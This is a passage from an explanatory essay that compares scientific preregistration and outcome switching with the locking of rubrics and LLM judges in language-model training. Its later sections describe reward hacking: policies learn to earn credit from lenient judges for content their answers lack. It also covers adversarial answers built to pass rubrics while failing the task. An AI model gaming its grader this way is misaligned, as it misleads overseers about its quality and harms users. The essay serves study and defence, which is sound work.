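| Hypotheses supported | 16 of 100 (16%) | 95 of 204 (46.6%) |
| Experiments with at least one supported hypothesis | 14 of 42 (33%) | 59 of 93 (63%) |

The second row guards against a few experiments with many related hypotheses producing the whole difference.

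Missing results do not explain the gap either. Of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies, 15 had no posted results. If those 15 tested as many hypotheses each as the others did, and all of those hypotheses succeeded, the registry's figure would still rise only to about 40%.

Self-selection is a harder problem, because people who volunteer for a demanding review may be more sceptical than their colleagues or may run tighter experiments. In a loosely run experiment, a participant who glimpses the hidden card will appear psychic however carefully the researcher planned the statistics. Wiseman and Watt checked that the two groups of studies had a similar mix of topics, but they accept that the groups may have differed in quality and in opportunities for fraud. They call their findings "indicative rather than definitive".

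The way Watt and Wiseman counted the results is another reason for caution. They decided which hypotheses counted as supported, and Watt had helped to found the registry. They do not report being blinded to which studies were registered. For *Registered reports*, their earlier study of a parapsychology journal, an assistant had removed the page that showed this.

The comparison also doesn't separate publication bias from p-hacking. Registered studies counted once their results were on the registry's website, even if no journal had published them, but unregistered studies counted only if a journal had published them. If unregistered hypotheses also succeeded 16% of the time, and all of the successes but only 22% of the failures reached a journal, about 46% of the published hypotheses would be successes even without any p-hacking. So the registry may have worked mainly by keeping failures visible,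 without changing how anyone analysed their data.

Even in the registry, 16% is more than three times the 5% expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and participants picking up ordinary sensory clues as possible reasons. According to Watt and Kennedy, the registry's reviewers check whether a plan is complete and clear, and leave it to peer review to judge whether it describes a good experiment, so they were not trying to catch such faults.

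### Scrutiny, permanence or a changed incentive?

Wiseman and Watt contrast their result with van den Akker and colleagues' finding that registration did not reduce positive results where researchers policed their own registrations. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce bias only with a lot of scrutiny and transparency. That is plausible, but the Koestler registry has both a reviewer and a permanent public record, and the record alone might have reduced the bias.

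Watt and Kennedy note that in 2014, researchers using the Open Science Framework could keep a registration private until they knew the results. They could then publish the plans of their successful studies and leave the others hidden. A permanent public record prevents this even if nobody reviews the plans.

As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* neither kept nor published the researchers' plans for its early Registered Reports, so nobody can check how closely researchers followed them. Even so, only 8.4% of the hypotheses in those reports were supported, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other articles. The lower figure is statistically compatible with the 5% expected by chance.

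| Arrangement | Outside review of the plan | Permanent public plan | Publication promised in advance | Positive results with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policed registration in psychology | No | Not always | No | 69% and 68% |
| Koestler registry | Yes, for completeness | Yes | No | 16% and 46.6% |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | Yes | No | Yes | 8.4% and 28.4% |
| Registered Reports in psychology | Yes, including the design | Often | Yes | 44% and 96% |

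All three arrangements with a large difference had outside review, which is some reason to think it matters. But each also had a promise of publication, permanence, or both. The promise of publication could explain the journal's result, and permanence could explain the registry's. The differences between rows also reflect different fields and ways of counting.

Randomised trials would help. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes trials that begin when reviewers ask for new data or analyses. Authors chosen at random write a plan for the extra work, and the journal accepts the article in principle if it approves the plan. The others revise in the usual way. A pilot had randomised only 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, so it provides no evidence yet about effects on bias. The trials also combine the approved plan with the promise of publication,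 so even a clear result would not show which of them had helped.

*Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research in psychology, found the evidence promising but still limited. It notes that the benefits may depend on how good the reviewing is, and calls for more research on the review process.

### Who should review a rubric, and what they should see

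The Koestler registry and Registered Reports involve different kinds of review, and a rubric needs both. One reviewer should check that the rubric is complete, meaning that each criterion has only one reading and the developer has specified the judge's prompt, the model version and what happens to unreadable answers. A careful colleague can do this without knowing any medicine. An expert, such as a physician for the parent's question about a feverish child, should judge whether the criteria describe a good answer. Neither reviewer should belong to a team that looks better when the scores go up.

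Both reviewers need to see everything that determines the score, including the weights and the rule for combining them. A physician who read only the list of fever criteria would probably approve it because each criterion is sensible, even though an answer can leave out the emergency advice and still score 10/15. Sample answers with their scores would make this flaw obvious.

Such samples are like the pilot data that researchers may include at Stage 1. They can come from an older model, or the developer can write them by hand. The criteria still count as precommitted if the developer fixes them before the judge scores any answers from the training run. But if the developer plans to compare two training methods, the reviewers should not see early scores from either, because they might prefer criteria that suit the method they expect to win.

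Since no physician will read 20,000 rubrics, reviewers could read the instructions that the rubric-writing model follows, plus a random sample of what it produces. If 5% of the rubrics share a serious fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Reading the sample takes ten hours at ten minutes per rubric. The developer can then correct the instructions, regenerate the rubrics and have the reviewers read a fresh sample.

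### A decision that does not depend on the score

A journal can promise to publish a study whatever it finds. Because a developer can't sensibly promise to release a model however it turns out, the closest equivalent is a promise to report the training run, including its final scores and any independent evaluation, even if the results are embarrassing. The team then gains less from finding a flattering way to score the model, and failed runs stay on record.

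The developer can also decide beforehand what will count in favour of release, and choose something other than the score used in training. Otherwise the team has a reason to adjust the scoring.

As a third commitment, a developer could agree not to declare an approved rubric flawed just because the scores are disappointing. Stage 2 reviewers are similarly barred from raising new objections to a method they approved, which stops them from finding fault with it only because they dislike the result. Some faults appear only after training has begun, so the developer also needs a rule for correcting them that doesn't depend on whether the correction raises the score.

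All three commitments change people's incentives, but they don't change what the policy learns, because the algorithm reinforces high-scoring answers no matter who approved the rubric. A reviewer therefore has to look for ways a bad answer could earn a good score, which reviewers of a scientific plan can mostly ignore.

### Attacking the rubric before training starts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a rubric for a prompt, and then the following steps repeat:

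1. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task badly. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
2. A separate judge scores the answer. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge reads the task, the answer and the alleged fault, but not the criteria or the score. It decides whether the fault is real and whether it does substantial harm.
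4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The system accepts the change if the bad answer now loses marks and a further model agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks because the original rubric covered only the name of the capital. An attack on the fever rubric might produce a brief answer that scores 15/15 by meeting all four criteria but also claims that antibiotics cure every fever.

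Hiding the criteria in the third step is a sensible precaution, because a judge shown that the answer had passed every criterion might be more lenient about its faults.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They measured how often the rubric gave the better answer the higher score, with ties counted as half.

| How the rubric was made | Better answer scored higher |
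|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible faults | 71.7% |
| Revised using passing answers that were not deliberately bad | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor process | 77.1% |

Describing possible faults in a rubric helped little, and on one set of difficult chat questions it reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that revising a rubric to fix unconfirmed faults can make it penalise good answers. If the same is true when humans review a rubric, a developer should ask them for a bad answer that the rubric would pass, because a written comment alone may make the rubric worse.

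The partial versions also lacked the quality judge's confirmation, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from attacking the rubric and how much from checking that each attack had found a real fault. The improvement did not come from adding many criteria, as the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user prompts. One of their tests was a hard subset of HealthBench, which nobody had used to write the training rubrics.

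| Policy | Before training | Trained on unreviewed rubrics | Trained on RubricArmor rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

Training on unreviewed rubrics barely helped, while training on the repaired rubrics produced modest gains of two to three points for all three policies. On more general tests, policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures.

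This is good evidence that looking for faults before training produces better rubrics, and some evidence that it produces better policies. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because Yang and colleagues did not track whether the training score and answer quality diverged during training, and they describe their own evidence on that point as indirect. GPT-4.1-mini scored the policies during training and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, graded the trained policies, so both may have missed the same faults.

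RubricArmor also lacks the outside reviewer that a Registered Report has. The same language model wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the faults and made the repairs, following different instructions each time. If that model has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure fevers, it will not report the claim as a fault. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. Using a different model as the quality judge, or having physicians confirm a sample of the faults, would bring the method closer to independent review.

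The attacker's search is also shorter than training. The attacker had at most seven rounds against each rubric, while the policy wrote eight answers to every prompt in each of three training passes, a total of 48,000 answers. A trick that earns points on one prompt can spread to others, so the policy may still find faults that the attacker missed.

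## Keeping to the criteria and checking that others did

Reviewing a rubric achieves little if the developer later changes it quietly, or reports a different score from the one the reviewers approved. Scientists often depart from their plans without telling readers, some to get a better result, many because they are in a hurry, and a few for good reasons. Journals seldom check. AI developers can do the same, and they also depend on judges whose scores can change while the rubric stays the same.

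### Ways out of a plan

In outcome switching, a team registers one primary outcome, finds no effect on it, and reports a more successful outcome as if it had been the primary one. The team can also keep the outcome but change the timing, for example by reporting depression scores at twelve weeks when it had planned to report them at eight.

Registering late gives a team even more freedom, because the team can write the plan to fit the results. Late registration isn't always deceptive. *The N250 event-related potential as an index of face familiarity*, a small brain-recording study, openly reports that the researchers registered their methods after analysing the data. The journal had accepted the article without seeing the results, but the researchers already knew them. They excluded four of their 20 participants, one for accuracy below 60%, and a registration made afterwards can't show when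 they chose that cutoff.

A team can also register several plans and later point to the one that worked. This is easiest when a registry lets people keep entries private, as the Open Science Framework did in 2014. Conflicting documents also let a team choose among plans afterward, even if nobody intended it. One medical trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period across two registries and a protocol.

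Finally, a team can leave a failed study unpublished, or publish it and say nothing about what changed.

### What medical journals did when someone checked

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covers every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that tells authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. The team compared each article with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They accepted any change the authors disclosed, whatever the reason.

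Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guideline at least once. The articles reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without identifying them as unplanned. For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter listing the discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
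|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 44% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The 87% includes minor lapses. A typical trial had about 12 planned secondary outcomes, so it was easy to omit one. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any omission changed a trial's conclusion. The 13 trials that left out at least one primary outcome altogether are more worrying.

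Journals where a larger share of trials had public protocols also had better records of reporting primary outcomes as planned. Perhaps authors keep to their plan more closely when readers can see all of it. But where no protocol was available, the team relied on registry entries, which editors said were often vague or out of date, so some of the apparent outcome switching may reflect poor entries. The pattern could also be due to chance, since only three trials came from the *BMJ* and five from *Annals*.

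The editors' replies help to explain why misreporting persists. Editors at *Annals* objected that planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship" and that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but Goldacre's team did not object to open changes, and trial authors had declared only 14% of the new outcomes as new. Editors at the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, though they had published dozens of unplanned ones. Those at the *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

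Editors made mistakes too. Those at the *New England Journal* insisted that one outcome said to be missing was in the article, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Across all 58 trials, the letters led to one formal correction of how a trial had reported its outcomes.

### Evasion, haste and good reasons

If researchers drop outcomes only because they are in a hurry, they should drop successful ones about as often as failed ones, so the direction of the changes is a clue to their cause. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, eight of which had checked the direction. In half of the trials, switching outcomes had favoured a significant result. The reviewers thought the true share was probably higher, because they often could not see every outcome that a team had measured. Bennett and colleagues found a similar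 pattern in sports science, where the hypotheses that researchers omitted were mostly ones that had failed.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 psychology studies with their plans and found frequent undisclosed deviations. Researchers mostly measured variables as planned, but they deviated more often in how they collected data, which statistical model they used and whom they excluded.

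A p-hacker can exploit the choice of statistical models and exclusions, but plans also tend to describe these choices badly, so a researcher could easily forget what the plan required. The project drew on studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration, according to a summary from IOPS, a graduate school for psychometrics. Studies whose authors didn't seek such recognition probably did no better.

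In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined research that records the brain's electrical activity. Of 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports, 92 had led to published papers, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Some of the other 293 were probably still under way, so they don't all count as hidden failures.

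The team scored the published papers on eight items, such as sample size, exclusions and statistical methods. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully matched their plans, and the average match was 60%. If each paper had a 60% chance of matching its plan on each item, independently of the others, fewer than 2% would have matched on all eight. Some research teams were evidently much more careful than others, so the average is a poor guide to any one paper.

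Clayson attributes unreported changes to haste and does not infer fraud. Researchers short of time may not bother to report a small change that they expect to make no difference. The low scores also include details that a paper left out but that may have gone as planned. Clayson and colleagues published their own study as a Registered Report and listed its deviations.

Keeping to the plan can also be a mistake. In *A multilab investigation into the N2pc as an indicator of attentional selectivity*, Constant, Mandal and Asanowicz repeated a 1996 experiment on attention in several laboratories. Brain-recording studies average the signal over a window of time after an image appears, and a response that comes slightly early or late can fall outside a fixed window. The replication succeeded for shapes but "technically failed" for colours. The researchers think this exposes a problem with choosing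 windows in advance. A team in this position should report the planned result first, then show what a better window would have found and explain why that window is better.

The reason for a deviation matters less to readers than whether the researchers knew how it would affect the results when they made it. A team has little opportunity for bias if it widens the window before seeing which condition gives which signal. After a failed test, its scientific argument for widening the window may be equally good, but readers should ask whether it would have made the same argument if the test had succeeded.

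### A preregistered project with an unregistered claim

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reports encouraging results from laboratories at four universities that spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings. According to Neuroscience News, the laboratories used practices regarded as the gold standard, including preregistration and large samples.

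*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. According to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the retraction followed a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice, part of which appears in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), gives several reasons. The researchers reported preregistration but had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the article's title. They had chosen outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and misstated what the project was originally meant to test.

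The retraction shows that knowing about the problem is not enough to avoid it. Two of the authors, Nosek and Ebersole, had co-written *The Preregistration Revolution*, and a third, Nelson, had co-written *False-Positive Psychology*. The retraction does not show that the 16 findings are false.

An AI developer could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Locking 20,000 rubrics fixes how the judge scores each answer, but the developer still has to turn the scores into a claim. That claim could use the average score, the share of answers above some threshold, or how often the new model beats the old one. If the developer chooses among these after seeing the results for all three, the claim isn't preregistered, even though every rubric is.

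### The rubric stays the same and the judge changes

Locking a rubric fixes its text, but the scores also depend on the model that applies it and the computers that run the model. Two preregistered studies from 2026 measured how much these can vary.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 219 points more than the harshest. Yet all 12 models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who checked only that correlation would have missed the difference in leniency.

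Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same company, using the same essays and rubric.

| Change of judge | Average change in marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A uniformly harsher judge would do little damage in a training loop like Gunjal and colleagues', because the algorithm compares 16 answers to the same prompt with one another, and their order stays the same if they all lose the same number of points. But a developer who tracks the average score would see it fall even though the answers had not got worse, and might stop a good run or change a good rubric. A different judge may also order the answers differently. Agreement with human marks changed in four of the five comparisons, though part of that change probably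 reflects the harsher or more lenient marking.

Developers can't always avoid a change. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider of one judge, Sonnet 4, withdrew access to the model between the Portuguese and English parts. The plan prohibited a substitute, so Sunkavalli reported no English results for that judge.

Rewording a rubric can also change which judges are harsher than others. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, about 95% of pairs of judges kept the same order from lenient to harsh, compared with only about 78% for the English rubric. A developer who tidies the wording of a locked prompt may therefore end up grading by a different standard.

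Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a judge model to rank ten candidates and sent 100 identical requests again a day later. They required the complete ranking to be the same in 99 of them, but it was the same in 78. The model's name and all the other technical details that they recorded were the same both times.

The mismatches are more likely to come from how providers batch requests than from an unannounced overnight update. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can reverse the order of two candidates that the judge rates almost equally. A follow-up experiment gave evidence against an update, because requests repeated within the same day matched about 80% of the time, the same rate as requests repeated on different days. Four providers had similar problems. When Zhu and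 Zhang ran a model themselves, with software designed to prevent such differences, its results were more consistent only when the server had little traffic.

This result applies to whole rankings, so it does not mean that a fifth of the AI judge's decisions are arbitrary. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairwise comparisons, and one reversal makes the whole ranking count as a failure. In the same 100 repeats, the judge chose the same winner 95 times and ordered 98.6% of the pairs the same way. Zhu and Zhang reported a failure because they had committed to the strictest measure in advance. If they had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have called the same judge almost perfectly stable.

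They also accept that their tasks made matters worse. In the first of their two campaigns, about 84% of the arithmetic problems had four candidate solutions that were all correct or all incorrect, so there was little to rank. They had fixed their pass marks without first measuring how consistent any judge could be. They estimate that a pilot with 2% of the calls would have shown that the pass marks were unattainable.

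Asking a judge several times and averaging the marks reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently harsh. To detect systematic shifts, a developer can keep a fixed set of answers and have the judge mark them again at intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. The developer has to collect the first marks early, because the provider may later withdraw the judge.

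### The same routes in AI training

Most of the ways scientists depart from a research plan have a counterpart in AI training. AI researchers have documented some of these counterparts, by reporting a case or measuring the effect on scores. The rest are inferred from the comparison with science.

| Route in science | Counterpart in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the outcome | Choosing which measure to report after seeing the results | Effect documented by Zhu and Zhang; use as an evasion inferred |
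| Changing when to measure it | Choosing a checkpoint after scoring them all | Inferred |
| Changing how to measure it | Rewording the judge's prompt | Effect documented by Sunkavalli |
| | Swapping the judge's version | Effect documented by Sunkavalli |
| Excluding inconvenient data | Dropping answers that the grader failed to score | Documented and disclosed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
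| Registering after seeing data | Locking the criteria after seeing some results | Documented and disclosed by Zhu and Zhang |
| Registering several plans | Locking several rubrics and presenting only the successful one | Inferred |
| Leaving a study unpublished | Leaving out a failed training run | Inferred |

The documented cases show that developers have the opportunity to change the scoring and that doing so can have a large effect, but none shows a developer doing it to get a flattering result. Outsiders would find it hard to document the inferred routes, because only the developer knows how many runs and rubrics there were.

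A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from one stage of training. Developers can reasonably keep the best one, but the score they used to choose it tends to overstate its quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

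### Hiding the results from whoever chooses the method

Blinding lets analysts see the data but hides the result. An analyst might receive a dataset in which someone has shuffled the outcome column. She can spot missing values and odd distributions and choose methods that suit them, without learning whether the data support the hypothesis. She then runs the finished analysis on the unshuffled data.

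Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) compared blinding with preregistration in a project where 120 teams analysed the same data on religion and well-being. 61 teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 blinded teams developed theirs on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and in fewer respects when they did. Blinding probably reduced deviations because teams could fit their plans to the data they actually had, which removed many of the honest reasons to deviate. It did not save time overall.

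For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is to shuffle the labels that show which training method or checkpoint produced each answer. The team can then read real answers, find criteria that the judge misreads, and fix the judge's prompt without learning which method is ahead. The team locks the prompt before anyone restores the labels. This works for comparing finished models but is harder during a run, when every answer comes from the same policy and the team can see the score rising.

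The judge needs blinding too. A developer can remove labels like those that swayed Marioriyad and colleagues' judges, and can also hide the judge's own marks on the other criteria. When a judge marks several qualities at once, its overall impression tends to affect each mark, which examiners call a halo effect. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges mark each quality in a separate request, which roughly halved the halo effect. This takes one request per criterion for each answer, which adds up quickly with 30 criteria and hundreds of thousands of answers.

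Neither kind of blinding is complete, because a model's style may reveal which answers are its own.

### Comparing the plan with the report

Journals rely on reviewers to notice deviations, but few reviewers look. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34% of medical reviewers had consulted a trial registry in the previous two years. Their free tool, RegCheck, uses a language model to make the comparison quicker:

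1. The user supplies the registration and the paper, and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or primary outcome.
2. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item.
3. A language model reads those passages and answers "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". It handles each item in a separate request, so that a mistake about one does not affect the next.
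4. The report links each answer to the exact passages, and the user decides whether the model was right and whether the difference matters.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial, in which RegCheck flags three deviations among eleven items. The trial replaced the average change in blood sugar with the share of patients who reached a target. It raised the kidney-function threshold for excluding patients from 30 to 45. It also enrolled 212 people instead of the planned 300, which the paper openly attributes to slow recruitment. RegCheck flags all three because it checks for differences, and a person then decides which are suspicious. When it can't find a planned secondary outcome, it returns "insufficient evidence", since the result may be in a supplement that nobody uploaded.

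RegCheck's accuracy is still uncertain. Cummins and colleagues say it has caught deviations their own team missed, but they have not yet published a formal test. Such a test is difficult because people disagree about what counts as a deviation. The tool can repeat each judgement several times and take the most common answer, but this reduces only random variation.

For a training run, much of the comparison needs no language model. A program can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the rubric, prompt and judge version match the locked copies. A tool like RegCheck would be more useful for checking whether the headline claim in the written report is the one the developer registered.

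### Keeping a deviation log

A deviation log records each departure when it happens, so that nobody has to reconstruct it months later. For the rubric about a feverish child, two entries might look like this:

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Word limit raised from 200 to 250 | Judge replaced by its successor |
| Reason | A physician found 200 words too few for advice about newborns | The provider withdrew the old version |
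| Had the team seen scores from this run? | No | Yes |
| Effect on the score | None yet, as training had not begun | The new judge marks the same 100 stored answers 6 points lower |

Readers can use the third row to judge how suspicious to be, and the fourth to judge how much the change matters. Whenever possible, the developer should report the result both with and without the change. If the developer planned a change from the start, with a rule for when to make it, it is not a deviation, but it still belongs in the log.

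The log should also record extra analyses. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that AI judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human markers. A later check, which used the same essays for both, suggested the opposite. The check was a better comparison, but Sunkavalli commissioned it after seeing the first result and admits that it might not have been commissioned if that result had been reversed. Readers who know this can treat the question as open, as Sunkavalli does.

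A log's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, unless software makes the entries. Zhu and Zhang's system recorded every request before and after sending it, including failed attempts, in a file that allowed additions but no edits. It also fingerprinted the finished records so that later changes would show. A similar record of every training run and every call to the judge would make it much harder to leave out a failed run or an unfavorable score. Zhu and Zhang also disclosed that they had locked part of their second plan after seeing two early results, so they do not describe that campaign as fully fixed in advance.

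## Training against fixed criteria: how the model comes to exploit them

Even if a developer fixes the rubric in advance, blinds the judge and logs every change, the policy may still learn to score well without answering well. Those precautions restrain the developer and the judge, but training still favours any answer that the judge overrates. Scientists don't have this problem because their data don't change to suit the registered test.

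### Selection moves from the analyses to the answers

A researcher who commits to one test instead of choosing among ten cuts the risk of a false positive from 40% to 5%, and locking a rubric limits a judge in much the same way. But in a training loop like Gunjal and colleagues', the algorithm still chooses among the policy's 16 answers to each prompt, and it favours those that were scored too high by mistake.

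Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the judge's error. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed across answers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 answers has an expected score of about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score.

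| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the top answer | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the top score is error, even though the criteria never changed and the judge is right on average. Selection still helps, because the top answer is better than a typical one, but the developer needs about 100 answers to get the quality that 16 would give with a perfect judge.

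A laboratory would get the same inflation if it ran one preregistered study 16 times and published only the best result. A registry can expose that by listing all 16 studies. In training, favouring the best answers is how the policy learns, so the developer can't simply stop.

A judge's errors can do lasting harm when the policy can learn to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's error into random noise and bias, which is a consistent preference for something other than quality. If an answer scores well through noise, the policy has nothing to exploit, because noise is as likely to lower the next similar answer's score as to raise it. If it scores well because the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the policy can write longer answers next time.

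Error can also make up a larger share of the score as training proceeds. Suppose the policy has made the easy improvements, so the variance in its answers' quality has fallen to 0.25 while the variance of the error is still 1. Quality then accounts for only a fifth of the top answer's score. Quality never falls in this example, but in practice it can fall when the feature that raises the judge's score makes the answer worse, as padding does.

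### What a lenient judge teaches

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rise in score came from this kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model that Gunjal and colleagues had used, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. They did two runs for each subject, changing only the training judge.

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria when grading the untrained policy's answers. When it disagreed, it was more often too generous than too strict. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with that majority on 92% of the criteria in both subjects. It also costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often use weak judges.

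The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. Suppose the training judge newly credits the feverish-child answer with emergency advice (5 points) and an aspirin warning (3 points), but all three reference judges find only the emergency advice. The share is 3/8, or 38%. If at least one reference judge had accepted the warning, the share would have been zero, so the measure is cautious.

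| Training judge | Subject | New credits that all three reference judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was not in the answer, according to the reference judges. One benefit of keeping the criteria fixed throughout the run is that a changing standard can't explain the rise.

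Part of the rise may come from random judge error rather than exploitation. As training goes on, the policy consistently meets the easy criteria, so they stop counting as new. The remaining criteria are mostly unmet, and a judge that makes random mistakes will credit some of them at each check, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. But the answers also stopped improving. The medical policy's score from the reference judges rose from 25% of the available points to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

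HealthBench, which was not used in training, gave a similar result. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. So training with the weak judge was still better than no training, and the drop came from continuing too long.

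The problem persisted in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models wrote better answers, but the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper decline. The study came mainly from researchers at Scale AI, the company behind the Mahmoud study, and used the same training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but it trained newer policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, scored test answers using the same rubrics. The stronger judge's medical scores for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's scores fell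 from 67.5% to about 46%.

A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone would not make its scores fall while the other judge's rose. The late answers also looked worse, with repeated headings and lists of placeholders. In science, every late answer hit the length limit, so some of the drop may have come from answers being cut off.

*Rubric Dropout* attributes the problem partly to the rubric being fixed. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across thousands of prompts, so a policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying one can earn the points on almost every prompt, at every step. A fixed rubric plausibly contributes, but it can't be the whole cause, because the science scores still fell by 16 points when the reward left out a random half of the criteria at each step.

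### Three ways to get credit without meeting a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. A language model wrote a sentence explaining each mistake, and a second model sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples below illustrate these groups using the rubric for a feverish child.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
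|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The answer names one danger sign, and the criterion asks for two |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends only paracetamol, and the judge infers a warning against aspirin |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The answer says to be careful with medicines, and the judge counts that as the aspirin warning |

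The judge's prompt already required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass, with an exception for lists of examples. Partial answers were still the largest group, so an instruction like this probably doesn't remove the need to split compound criteria.

Both judges made much the same mix of mistakes in both subjects and throughout training, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. So the policy probably learned to write answers that touched on many of the right topics, rather than discovering a single trick. Such answers would have given the judge more chances to give undeserved credit.

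### Detecting the decline without another judge

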